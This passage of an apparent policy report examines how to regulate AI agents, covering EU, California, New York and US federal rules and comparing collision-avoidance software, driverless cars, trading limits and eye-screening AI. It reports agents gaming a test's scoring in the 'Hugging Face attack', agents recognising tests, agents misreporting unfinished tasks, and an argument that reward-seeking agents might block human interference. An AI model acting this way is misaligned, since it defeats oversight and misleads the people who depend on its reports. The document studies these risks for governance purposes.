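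Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. To win such a case, the Commission would have to persuade a court that the duty applied at the time of the tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that a company is still testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has adequate powers and mainly lacks resources, expertise and political support.

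The available penalties also suit products on sale better than models being tested. Withdrawing a model from the market does nothing if nobody can buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned that a company can say it has shut down the model involved and moved to another. Pandit suggested regulators might restrict models' internet access until the company fixes the problem, which would address the cause more directly. The AI Office could also check whether OpenAI and Anthropic reassessed risks after a serious incident, as they promised to do when they signed the code of practice.

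### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, which avoids part of the European argument. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". It must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use every quarter, and state in its incident reports whether internal use was involved.

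SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". Ten engineers trying a model for a week would probably not count, whereas a whole company relying on it every day probably would. A company has to decide where to draw the line, and which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures.

Quarterly reports can also come too late. If employees start using a model in early January and the company releases it in early March, the state will receive the summary of that internal use at the end of March, after the release. The company does not have to include the test data behind the summary, and Kwon and Casper find no procedure for checking its accuracy.

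Employees can fill some of this gap. SB 53 protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. Their reports could reveal a problem missing from a quarterly summary, but only if someone recognises it and is willing to risk their career.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has almost the same rules on internal use as California's law. It also requires large developers to register with the state, so regulators know which companies to ask, although they can't tell from the registration which models each company is using. Developers must report most critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike California's law, RAISE does not protect employees who report concerns.

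A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the federal government demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules could not stop the company from using that model internally. Regulators would also have to know such a model existed before they could ask for it.

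### Federal access before release

A June 2026 executive order instead called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licence requirement. Officials would have time to run some tests, but the company may already have been using the model for much longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release, so under such a framework the government would have had access for at most the last month.

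On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these measures together work like a licensing system, despite the order's wording.

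Companies have good reason to volunteer access if the government can force them to withdraw a model afterwards. But outsiders cannot easily tell what officials test or ask for. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

The rules therefore cover different moments in a model's life:

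| Moment | EU AI Act | SB 53 | US federal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Article 2(8) exempts work before market or service, but the Commission says duties for the most capable models start at pre-training | Reports of critical safety incidents | No known duty |
| Internal use | Probably covered when the company uses the system or its output in the EU, unless its sole purpose is scientific research | Review before extensive use, quarterly summaries and incident reports | No known duty |
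| The month before release | Risk assessment and a detailed report under the code | Preparation of the public report due at release | Voluntary government access |
| After release | Full duties, with possible restriction, withdrawal or recall | Incident reports and updated disclosures | Export controls, as in Anthropic's case |

### Monitoring inside the company

Between these checkpoints, outsiders depend mostly on the company to watch its own agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards).

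This would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, if the model is capable enough. Whether it would stop such an attack depends on how quickly the monitor raises an alarm and whether someone then halts the agents. A regulator could ask OpenAI for information on both, but SB 53 doesn't require the quarterly summaries to include it.

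## How have regulators approved other machines that no person checks in use?

Regulators have approved onboard computers that issue instructions to climb or descend when two airliners are 15 to 35 seconds from a possible collision. The pilot can disobey, but has no time to work out whether the instruction is right. Regulators have also let trading programs send orders faster than anyone can read them and let software diagnose eye disease without a doctor. In 2026 they agreed on global rules for cars without drivers. Nobody reviews the individual decisions in these cases, so regulators had to rely on other safeguards.

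### Collision avoidance: a table too large to read

Large airliners have carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II since the 1990s. It follows a long list of if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand. In 2008 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing a replacement, ACAS X. Its designers state what they want, and a computer works out the best advice to give pilots.

The designers supply probabilities for how aircraft move from one second to the next. They also supply costs, which are very high for a collision and low for an unnecessary alert. The computer starts at the moment when the horizontal distance between the planes is zero and works backwards, one second at a time. For each situation s with t seconds left, it picks the advice a with the lowest expected cost:

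J(s, t) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′, t − 1)]

Here c is the immediate cost of the advice, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. Aerospace America's *Examining the aerospace industry's next-generation software* describes the result for airliners, ACAS Xa, as a table of 4.5 million situations with the best advice for each. In flight, the computer only looks up the advice. Engineers can explain the method, but nobody can read the whole table and confirm that every entry is sensible.

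The FAA sets a maximum failure rate for most aircraft parts, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but for collision avoidance it compares the risk with and without the system. According to Aerospace America, TCAS II cuts the risk of collision by 97% when both planes carry it, and ACAS Xa cuts it by about 98.5%. The developers ran ACAS Xa through millions of simulated encounters and 180,000 real ones that radar stations had recorded near busy airports. The FAA then began flight tests to validate the simulations.

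EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) also compares ACAS Xa with TCAS II, using simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Analysts based the encounters on more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, after removing the effect of past TCAS alerts from the recorded flights. ACAS Xa was 16–24% safer than TCAS II when pilots followed its advice, and about 47% safer when one of the two pilots ignored it. It also issued about 60% fewer instructions to manoeuvre.

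ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS II in a few situations. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II was slightly more effective when both planes had a collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xa also gave advice in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. The missing alerts all involved planes that were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety as a result. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting the system but monitoring it in service, because future traffic might not resemble the recorded traffic.

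EU law has allowed ACAS Xa since March 2025, as FlightGlobal reported. The aviation agency EASA proposed the change in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), which left out a variant called ACAS Xo because nobody had assessed it for European airspace.

The worst failure involved the older system, TCAS II. In 2002, it told the crew of a Russian passenger plane over Germany to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller. The other plane was also descending, on the advice of its own TCAS, and the collision killed 71 people. The software had kept repeating its advice although one crew was not following it. Aerospace America reports that it took almost 15 years to prove a fix safe and get it approved, because changing one if-then rule can interfere with others. Developers can generate a new ACAS X table in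 10 to 15 minutes, though they still have to test it. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1 MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2019) also announced corrections to the new system's technical standard after the first companies to build the system found problems.

### What formal verification found

A simulation can only test the encounters that someone generates. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) tried to check the whole table. For each kind of advice, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys will never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other plane. They used a computer-checked proof to show that these "safe regions" are safe, given certain assumptions. They then compared the regions with the table's advice at about 649 billion combinations of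 position, speed and previous advice.

If the pilot took three seconds to react, 97.7% of the combinations passed. This figure includes cases in which no advice would have helped. In the other 2.3%, or about 15 billion combinations, the table's advice could lead to a near collision although different advice would have been safer. In one case, two planes were about to pass each other safely, one climbing and the other descending. ACAS X advised the climbing pilot to stop climbing, which put the plane on course for a near collision about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates and began to improve them.

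The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because Jeannin and colleagues assumed that a pilot follows the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second and would often have corrected itself. Their count also weights rare and common encounters equally. Passing the comparison does not fully guarantee safety, because the proof assumes perfect sensors and planes that fly straight, and the comparison skipped situations between the table's grid points. Regulators therefore still needed the simulations to estimate the remaining risk in normal traffic.

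The table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, took up more than 2 gigabytes. This was too much for some aircraft computers, so engineers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. An earlier certification method had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a network can go wrong at any point between two tested inputs.

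Their program searches for any input that would violate a stated requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds for every input in the range, including those nobody has simulated. The search is difficult because each of a network's 300 units either passes on its number or outputs zero, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The program first narrows the range of each number, which often shows whether a unit is on or off, and tries both possibilities only when it has to.

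Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. For a different requirement, they proved that 41 networks complied and ran out of time on four. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the original table, an error the engineers planned to correct by retraining. In another test, 35 of 36 networks violated a requirement, so the engineers had to judge whether the requirement itself was right. They decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable.

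Each of these networks takes in five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. A chatbot takes in any text, so its developers could not search its inputs this way.

### Driverless cars and the safety case

Self-driving cars encounter far more kinds of situations than a collision-avoidance system does, so no table or proof could cover them all. Regulators instead ask the manufacturer for a safety case and check how the company produced it.

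A company's safety case starts with a claim about what is safe and under which conditions. The company then argues that this claim follows from a set of smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Suppose it claims that its driverless taxis can safely carry passengers in one city, in dry weather, at up to 50 km/h. One of the smaller claims might be that the car stops for a pedestrian who steps into the road at night. The company could support this with thousands of simulated crossings, track tests with dummies and records of supervised driving. It would also have to show that the simulation is realistic, perhaps by recreating the track tests in simulation and comparing the stopping distances.

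An assessor looks for weak evidence and missing claims. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, for example, US investigators found that the car's designers had made no allowance for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. Small doubts also add up. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 99% likely, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is false.

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The regulations rely more on duties for manufacturers than on tests with a pass mark. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system that auditors examine, show that their test methods are credible, monitor their cars in use and report on the cars' performance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers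 must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a draft that requires a car to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The public can understand this standard, but assessors in different countries could disagree about whether a car meets it.

The forum adopted two texts. One is a technical regulation, which takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The other, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force but would let countries recognise one another's approvals. Under a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Manufacturers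 therefore cannot get an approval under it before the end of January 2027.

Monitoring cars in service depends on companies reporting honestly. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise later admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 fine. The UN rules require a data recorder in every car, so an authority that suspects a report is incomplete can compare it with the recorded data.

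### Why test drives cannot prove a car safe

A simpler approach would be to drive the cars until their record proved them safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far they would have to go. Americans were then dying in road accidents at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher:

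3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot establish that self-driving cars are safe before they go on sale. They estimated that the cars would need to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim being tested. To show with 95% confidence that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take more than 12 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need roughly 5 billion miles to show it, which would take more than 200 years.

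Crashes are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence faster. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) read from Kalra and Paddock's graph that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. A hundred cars could drive that in a year. But crash rates are a poor guide to death rates unless driverless cars crash in much the same ways as people do. For example, a car could have a low crash rate because it avoided nearly all minor bumps, but still have a high death rate because it sometimes failed to see a pedestrian.

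Companies also know more about a car than its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on the same mailing list, an engineer objected that nobody would put a car on the road without already having other reasons to trust it, and that the miles driven should add to that confidence. The engineer also warned that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, because the result depends heavily on people's initial confidence. That initial confidence has to come from the safety case.

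Larger fleets have since made it more realistic to drive those distances. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. But Waymo gathered most of that evidence while carrying the public, after regulators had already allowed its cars on the road.

### Automated trading: limits instead of proof

Financial regulators limit the damage a trading program can do, without asking anyone to prove that it makes good decisions. The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires a broker to have automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

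Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 without them. That summer, it installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, an old function on that server kept sending orders because it could not detect when they had been filled. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 for its customers.

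People had several chances to stop the faulty orders. The SEC found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight's tool for monitoring risk could not stop the orders because it was not connected to the system that sent them, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes. Once the staff noticed the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

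By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. At the average rate these positions grew, an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, even though nobody yet knew what was wrong. A proportional loss would have been about $7 million.

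In 2013, Knight paid a $12 million fine in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (Seward & Kissel, *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*). The rule was already in force in 2012, but Knight had not complied with it. An inspector could have found the gap in an afternoon by asking Knight to show a test order being blocked.

Other safeguards apply after orders have gone out. EU law requires firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They paused four times in March 2020. These halts protect the market from a general panic, but a disaster at one firm may not trigger them. On the day Knight lost $460 million, the index fell by less than 1%.

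### Eye disease: one trial in place of a doctor's review

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

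The FDA relied mainly on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). It recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never done so before and received four hours of training, so the trial tested the system as clinics would use it. Specialists at an independent reading centre separately judged the same eyes from more detailed images. The researchers had decided in advance that the software had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the others.

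The comparison covered 819 patients:

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |

The software detected 87.4% of the patients with the disease and cleared 89.5% of the rest, so it met both targets. Because the trial included only 198 patients with the disease, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 91%. The share of referrals that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, 73% of the referred patients had the disease. If only one in ten of the people tested had it, about half of the referrals would be false alarms.

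The experts judged these images once, at considerable expense, so that nobody would have to judge the images of every later patient. This works only if later patients and photographs resemble those in the trial. The FDA therefore authorised the software for use with one model of camera and excluded some patients, including those already diagnosed with the disease. It also created a category for similar products, whose developers must specify in advance which changes to the software could significantly affect its safety.

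Two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, won clearance in 2020 and 2022. The main benefit may be that more people get tested. In Wolf and colleagues' 2024 trial of 164 young people, everyone offered the AI test completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those whom doctors referred to a specialist.

A program can still perform worse in use than it did in a trial if the conditions differ. In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested seven AI screening programs on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. Each program detected between 51% and 86% of the diseased patients. The researchers did not name the products, so patients could not use the results to avoid the worst one. An authority that ran the same test could publish the names.

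### What made approval possible

The four cases had some useful conditions in common, though none had all of them to the same degree:

| | Task | Measure of harm | Data | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Advise on one manoeuvre | Near collisions | Millions of hours of radar records | Fixed until someone replaces the table |
| Driverless cars | Drive on approved roads | Crashes, injuries and deaths | Plentiful for crashes, scarce for deaths | Changes with software updates |
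| Automated trading | Buy and sell, by many strategies | Money lost | A record of every order | Changes often |
| Eye screening | Detect one disease | Missed disease and false referrals | Expert readings of 819 patients | Fixed between approved versions |
| General-purpose agents | Almost anything on a computer | Clear for some tasks only | Many logs, few confirmed right answers | Changes with the model, instructions and tools |

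Regulators could ask for direct evidence that a machine made good decisions when its task was narrow and its behaviour fixed. Driving is a broader task, so they ask for an argument that the vehicle is safe and keep checking that argument after approval. Trading firms change their strategies constantly, so regulators mostly gave up on judging the decisions and limited the losses instead.

General-purpose agents are most like trading programs, but the harm they can do is harder to add up. A broker can total every position in dollars and compare the sum with a limit, whereas an agent that reads email, edits files and talks to customers can do harm in ways that have no common unit. A company can cap what the agent spends, but it has no similar number for the harm done by sending a confidential letter to the wrong person.

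An agent can meet more of the conditions if it is given a narrower job. Suppose a city uses one only to match invoices with purchase orders. The harm would be a wrong payment, past invoices would provide thousands of cases with known answers, and the city could refuse updates until it had tested them. The city could also run a trial like the one for IDx-DR, with accountants as the independent experts. The same model would meet almost none of the conditions as the mayor's general assistant.

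### Which methods carry over to agents

Automatic limits carry over best to AI agents, because they work even when no one understands why the machine went wrong. Deciding what powers an agent should have is harder, but Knight's case already provides a practical test: ask a company to show that its limit blocks a forbidden action rather than only reporting it.

Comparing a machine with what it replaces is also useful. EUROCONTROL compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II in the same encounters, and the FAA did not require ACAS Xa to prevent every collision. A city could measure how many invoices its staff pay wrongly before it decides what error rate to accept from an agent. It should also compare results by type of invoice, as EUROCONTROL did by altitude, because an agent can do better than the staff on average but worse on some types.

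Replaying old cases is harder with AI agents. A radar recording remains useful when the software gives new advice, because simulators can calculate where the planes would have gone. But if an agent is negotiating with a supplier, the records stop being useful once it writes a different email from the one in them, because nobody knows what the supplier would have replied. Another AI system can play the supplier, but someone has to show that it behaves like a real one, which is the same problem a carmaker faces with its simulator.

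Safety cases are useful for agents because they expose assumptions. The charity whose agent reads donor records, for example, would have to state which permissions prevent a leak, and an assessor could test them. Test results are weaker evidence for an agent than for a collision-avoidance table, because an agent might recognise a test and act differently, which a table cannot do. Formal proof is useful mainly for small components around the agent, such as the program that enforces a payment limit.

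These approvals also took longer than AI developers usually allow. Europe allowed ACAS Xa 17 years after the FAA began work on it, and the evidence remained relevant because the system's purpose had hardly changed. AI companies replace the models inside their agents within months. A partial solution, based on the FDA's requirement for eye-screening software, is for the developer and regulator to agree beforehand which changes to an agent require a new trial and which need only a repeat of the old tests. A new underlying model would almost always require a new trial, so companies would have to choose between updating an approved agent less often and paying for trials more often.

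## Should an AI system's powers be limited to what can be checked?

A bank can let an AI agent summarise loan applications, recommend decisions or refuse loans. One model could do all three, but its mistakes do more harm when no person reviews its decisions before they affect customers. If people cannot check an agent more thoroughly, they can still give it less power. Proposals range from taking away a single permission to stopping companies from building certain agents or slowing down the whole industry.

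### The authority ceiling

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, argues that a financial institution should delegate only as much authority as it can later substantiate. If a bank's agent refuses a loan today and an examiner asks about it in six months, the bank has to explain why the agent refused and reconstruct how it reached the decision. Han calls any shortfall the verifiability gap:

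gap = verification required − verification available

If the bank has more evidence than it needs, the gap is zero. The bank needs more evidence as the agent moves from assisting people to recommending decisions, acting with approval and finally acting alone. The authority ceiling is the most power the bank can give the agent while keeping the gap at zero. The bank can raise this ceiling by keeping better records, but not by using a more capable model.

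Han's example is money laundering. Banks use software to flag suspicious transactions, and someone has to close each alert or escalate it for investigation. An AI agent could do this alone and write a convincing reason for every decision, but the reason a language model gives may not be what produced its answer. If the bank can't rely on the agent's explanations, Han suggests that a person should approve each decision to close an alert. The agent could still gather the evidence and recommend what to do.

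Evidence can also disappear after a decision. Han ran 32 invented financial cases through four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spanning 185 days, with the same instructions each time. The first two releases made the same decisions. The later two each changed about three of the 32 decisions, but the set of changed cases differed between them. Simpler models have the same problem. When Han retrained a basic credit-scoring formula on more data, 23 of 1,937 decisions changed, though overall accuracy hardly moved. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.558 to 0.549, just below the 0.55 threshold for refusal, so a refusal became a referral to a person. A bank that kept only the new version could not have reproduced the refusal.

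Han therefore wants banks to reauthorise an agent whenever its model, its arrangement of sub-agents or the evidence the banks keep changes materially. The experiments show that banks can lose the ability to reconstruct decisions, but Han leaves it to later research to establish whether banks with an authority ceiling make fewer mistakes.

A bank can also fully substantiate a bad decision. In one of Han's tests, a small model approved all 32 real loan applications, including 12 that the older scoring formula had refused. It gave identical answers every time, so it got a perfect score for reproducibility. A bank would need to test an agent's accuracy as well as its records before giving it more authority.

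One reason to limit AI systems more strictly than people is that a fault in a shared system can affect many lenders at once, while a loan officer's bad habit affects only that officer's cases. This reason holds even though a bank cannot rerun a loan officer's decision, and loan officers can also give reasons that had little to do with what they decided. Han examined mortgage filings from six large US states and found that two systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated credit decisions in each year from 2019 to 2023. A fault in these systems could therefore spread widely, though the filings do not show that they failed.

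### What the ceiling costs

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 money-laundering alerts a month and its agent recommends closing 9,000 of them. Reviewing each recommendation for 15 minutes would take 2,250 hours a month, or about 14 full-time analysts. A single analyst could review them all at one minute each, but would probably miss most of the agent's mistakes. Review also makes customers wait for decisions the agent could have made in seconds.

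To keep the evidence, the bank has to store what each sub-agent received and passed on, because one missing record can make the whole decision impossible to reconstruct. It may also need to keep using an old model after a better one comes out, which may not be possible if another company hosts the model. Han found that Claude Opus 5 no longer accepts the setting that makes a model's answers less random, which auditors would want to use when they repeat a decision. In such cases, Han advises delegating less or running a model on the bank's own computers, though that could mean using a weaker one.

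Some work would remain off limits to an AI system acting alone if its powers were limited to what can be checked. If a bank's agent negotiated with another company's agent and that company kept no records, the bank could not reconstruct the whole negotiation. The bank would have to keep its agent out of such deals or have a person approve the result.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

Approving each action makes little sense for an agent that takes dozens of actions an hour. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop the idea that people should do more of the work of oversight beforehand. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Before it starts, the researcher would write down four kinds of instruction, such as these:

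| Fixed in advance | For the correspondence agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages and arrange meetings |
| Permissions | May decline meetings, may not send out unpublished manuscripts |
| Considerations | Supervising students matters more than talking to journalists |
| Stopping conditions | Ask the researcher before answering a complaint or an unfamiliar kind of request |

The agent then works without approval until it meets a stopping condition. The researcher later reviews what it did over a longer period and revises the instructions. Suppose the researcher had forgotten to mention students, who tend to ask for meetings at short notice, when the calendar is already full. The agent might turn most of them away over a week. Each refusal would look reasonable, and the researcher would see the problem only by looking at them together. The revised instructions would help next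 week's students, but not those the agent had already turned away.

An agent can ignore written instructions, so Baum and colleagues want companies to combine training with restrictions inside and outside the agent. For example, a mail server that blocks certain attachments can protect a researcher's manuscript even if the agent disobeys. They also cite a test in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so the researcher should check the mail server's records as well as the agent's own account.

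Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this paperwork could create an illusion of control. By their definition, an agent follows a reason only if it would behave differently when the reason changed, so an inspector could test for this illusion by reversing the priority of students and journalists. If the agent's choices stayed the same, the document was not controlling the agent.

Baum and colleagues say people should postpone using the agent for high-risk work if they cannot express the limits properly, inspect the results or revise the instructions in time. This is a moral standard, and the paper leaves open whether the AI Act requires the same. The approach assumes that people will recognise a bad pattern when they see one. A researcher can notice neglected students, but an oncologist looking through a hundred unfamiliar drug combinations might not notice that the agent was choosing badly.

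### Banning some machine judgments

Albert and Brown would ban some uses of machine judgment outright, such as governments identifying criminals with facial recognition and drones killing targets that no person has approved. They object to facial recognition because a false match can deprive an innocent person of their liberty, and false matches are more common for minorities. They admit that a ban is crude and could prevent useful inventions.

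The case against facial recognition gets weaker as the software improves. If it became more accurate than eyewitnesses, a ban could lead to more wrongful arrests. Lawmakers who ban a use because of its error rate should therefore review the ban as that rate changes. The case against autonomous killing depends less on accuracy, because nobody can reverse a death and many people think a person should take responsibility for it.

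For other uses, Albert and Brown want oversight that depends on the risk. A person should check a weapon's target before it fires, but a lender could review a sample of credit decisions afterwards, because it can reverse them. They would also treat unexpected judgments as a risk to prevent. This goes too far, since an unexpected judgment is often what people wanted. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised experts and did no harm, because a move in a board game can affect only the game. Rules that limit what an unexpected judgment can affect would preserve more of the system's value than rules that try to prevent such judgments.

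### Agents that nobody could test safely

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that some agents would be too dangerous even to test. They were concerned with agents that learn from rewards and plan far ahead to collect as much reward as possible. People can withhold the reward, so a sufficiently capable agent might collect more by preventing them from interfering.

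It is hard to test safely whether an agent would cause a disaster if it had the opportunity. The agent may recognise the test and behave well unless the opportunity is real, in which case the test itself could cause the disaster. Cohen and his co-authors therefore proposed that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should control the resources needed to build them. The proposal would not affect most AI systems, such as a program that screens photographs for eye disease, because they do not make long-term plans.

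The argument is mostly theoretical. The Hugging Face attack gives it some support, although those agents seem to have been trying to get their test's scoring rules rather than lasting control over people.

Regulators would also find it hard to decide which agents to ban. They would need to identify agents that were too capable before anyone built them, so they could not rely on testing finished agents. They could limit the computing power used in training, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. The ban would also prevent more useful work now than it would have in 2024, because public models can already complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and companies buy agents partly for their ability to plan. A limit set too low would remove many useful products, but someone might build a dangerous agent before reaching a limit set too high.

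### Slowing development so that checks can catch up

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay's opening argument gives no calculation for this forecast.

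The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and to find ways of verifying that everyone complies.

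Slower progress would make testing easier. At the pace METR reported in November, a test that takes six months to prepare has to suit models that can handle tasks about three times as long as today's models can. If progress were half as fast, the tasks would be only about 1.8 times as long. The extra time would help only if companies used it to improve their tests and fix the problems they found.

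The idea already had support inside the companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators. But other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

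China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei's essay promises that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead, which gives China some reason for suspicion. It would be hard to persuade China to accept an agreement that keeps the US ahead. Such an agreement would also be hard to enforce, partly because leading AI systems depend on massive computing infrastructure, as Scientific American points out, and someone would have to monitor it.

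The main commitment that Anthropic and OpenAI have made is to let in evaluators. This burdens them least because it does not by itself slow AI development. A company that slowed down alone could lose customers and researchers to its competitors, and someone else would still release the dangerous model. Letting in evaluators could still be useful, because no company will trust an agreement to slow down unless someone can check that its competitors are keeping to it.

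### How much value the limits give up

The main objection to limiting an AI system's powers to what people can check is that the limit can remove the ability that made the system worth buying. A bank might use an agent because it finds patterns of money laundering that no analyst can see. If an analyst has to approve every decision, the bank can act only on the patterns the analyst finds convincing.

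Loss limits like those in automated trading avoid part of the problem, but only where the harm can be totaled as a single number. Three other methods let an agent use more of its ability.

People can give an AI system freedom over actions they can reverse. A programming agent can rewrite a file if the company keeps the old version and tests the new one before customers use it. The government with a thirty-year electricity plan could start with the projects that make sense under several different plans and postpone the rest. But someone has to notice a mistake in time to undo it. A bank that reopens an alert cannot recover money that has already left the country. Even Albert and Brown's example of credit is only partly reversible. If a lender reverses its refusal of a mortgage after a month, the applicant may already have lost the house.

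A delay before the agent's decision takes effect can also help. Suppose an agent receives an email asking it to send a supplier's payments to a new bank account. If the company holds the first payment for a day, an employee can phone the supplier to check whether the request is genuine. The delay is useful because it gives the employee time to learn something. But the oncologist would learn almost nothing by waiting a day before using an unfamiliar drug combination, and a patient in septic shock cannot wait at all.

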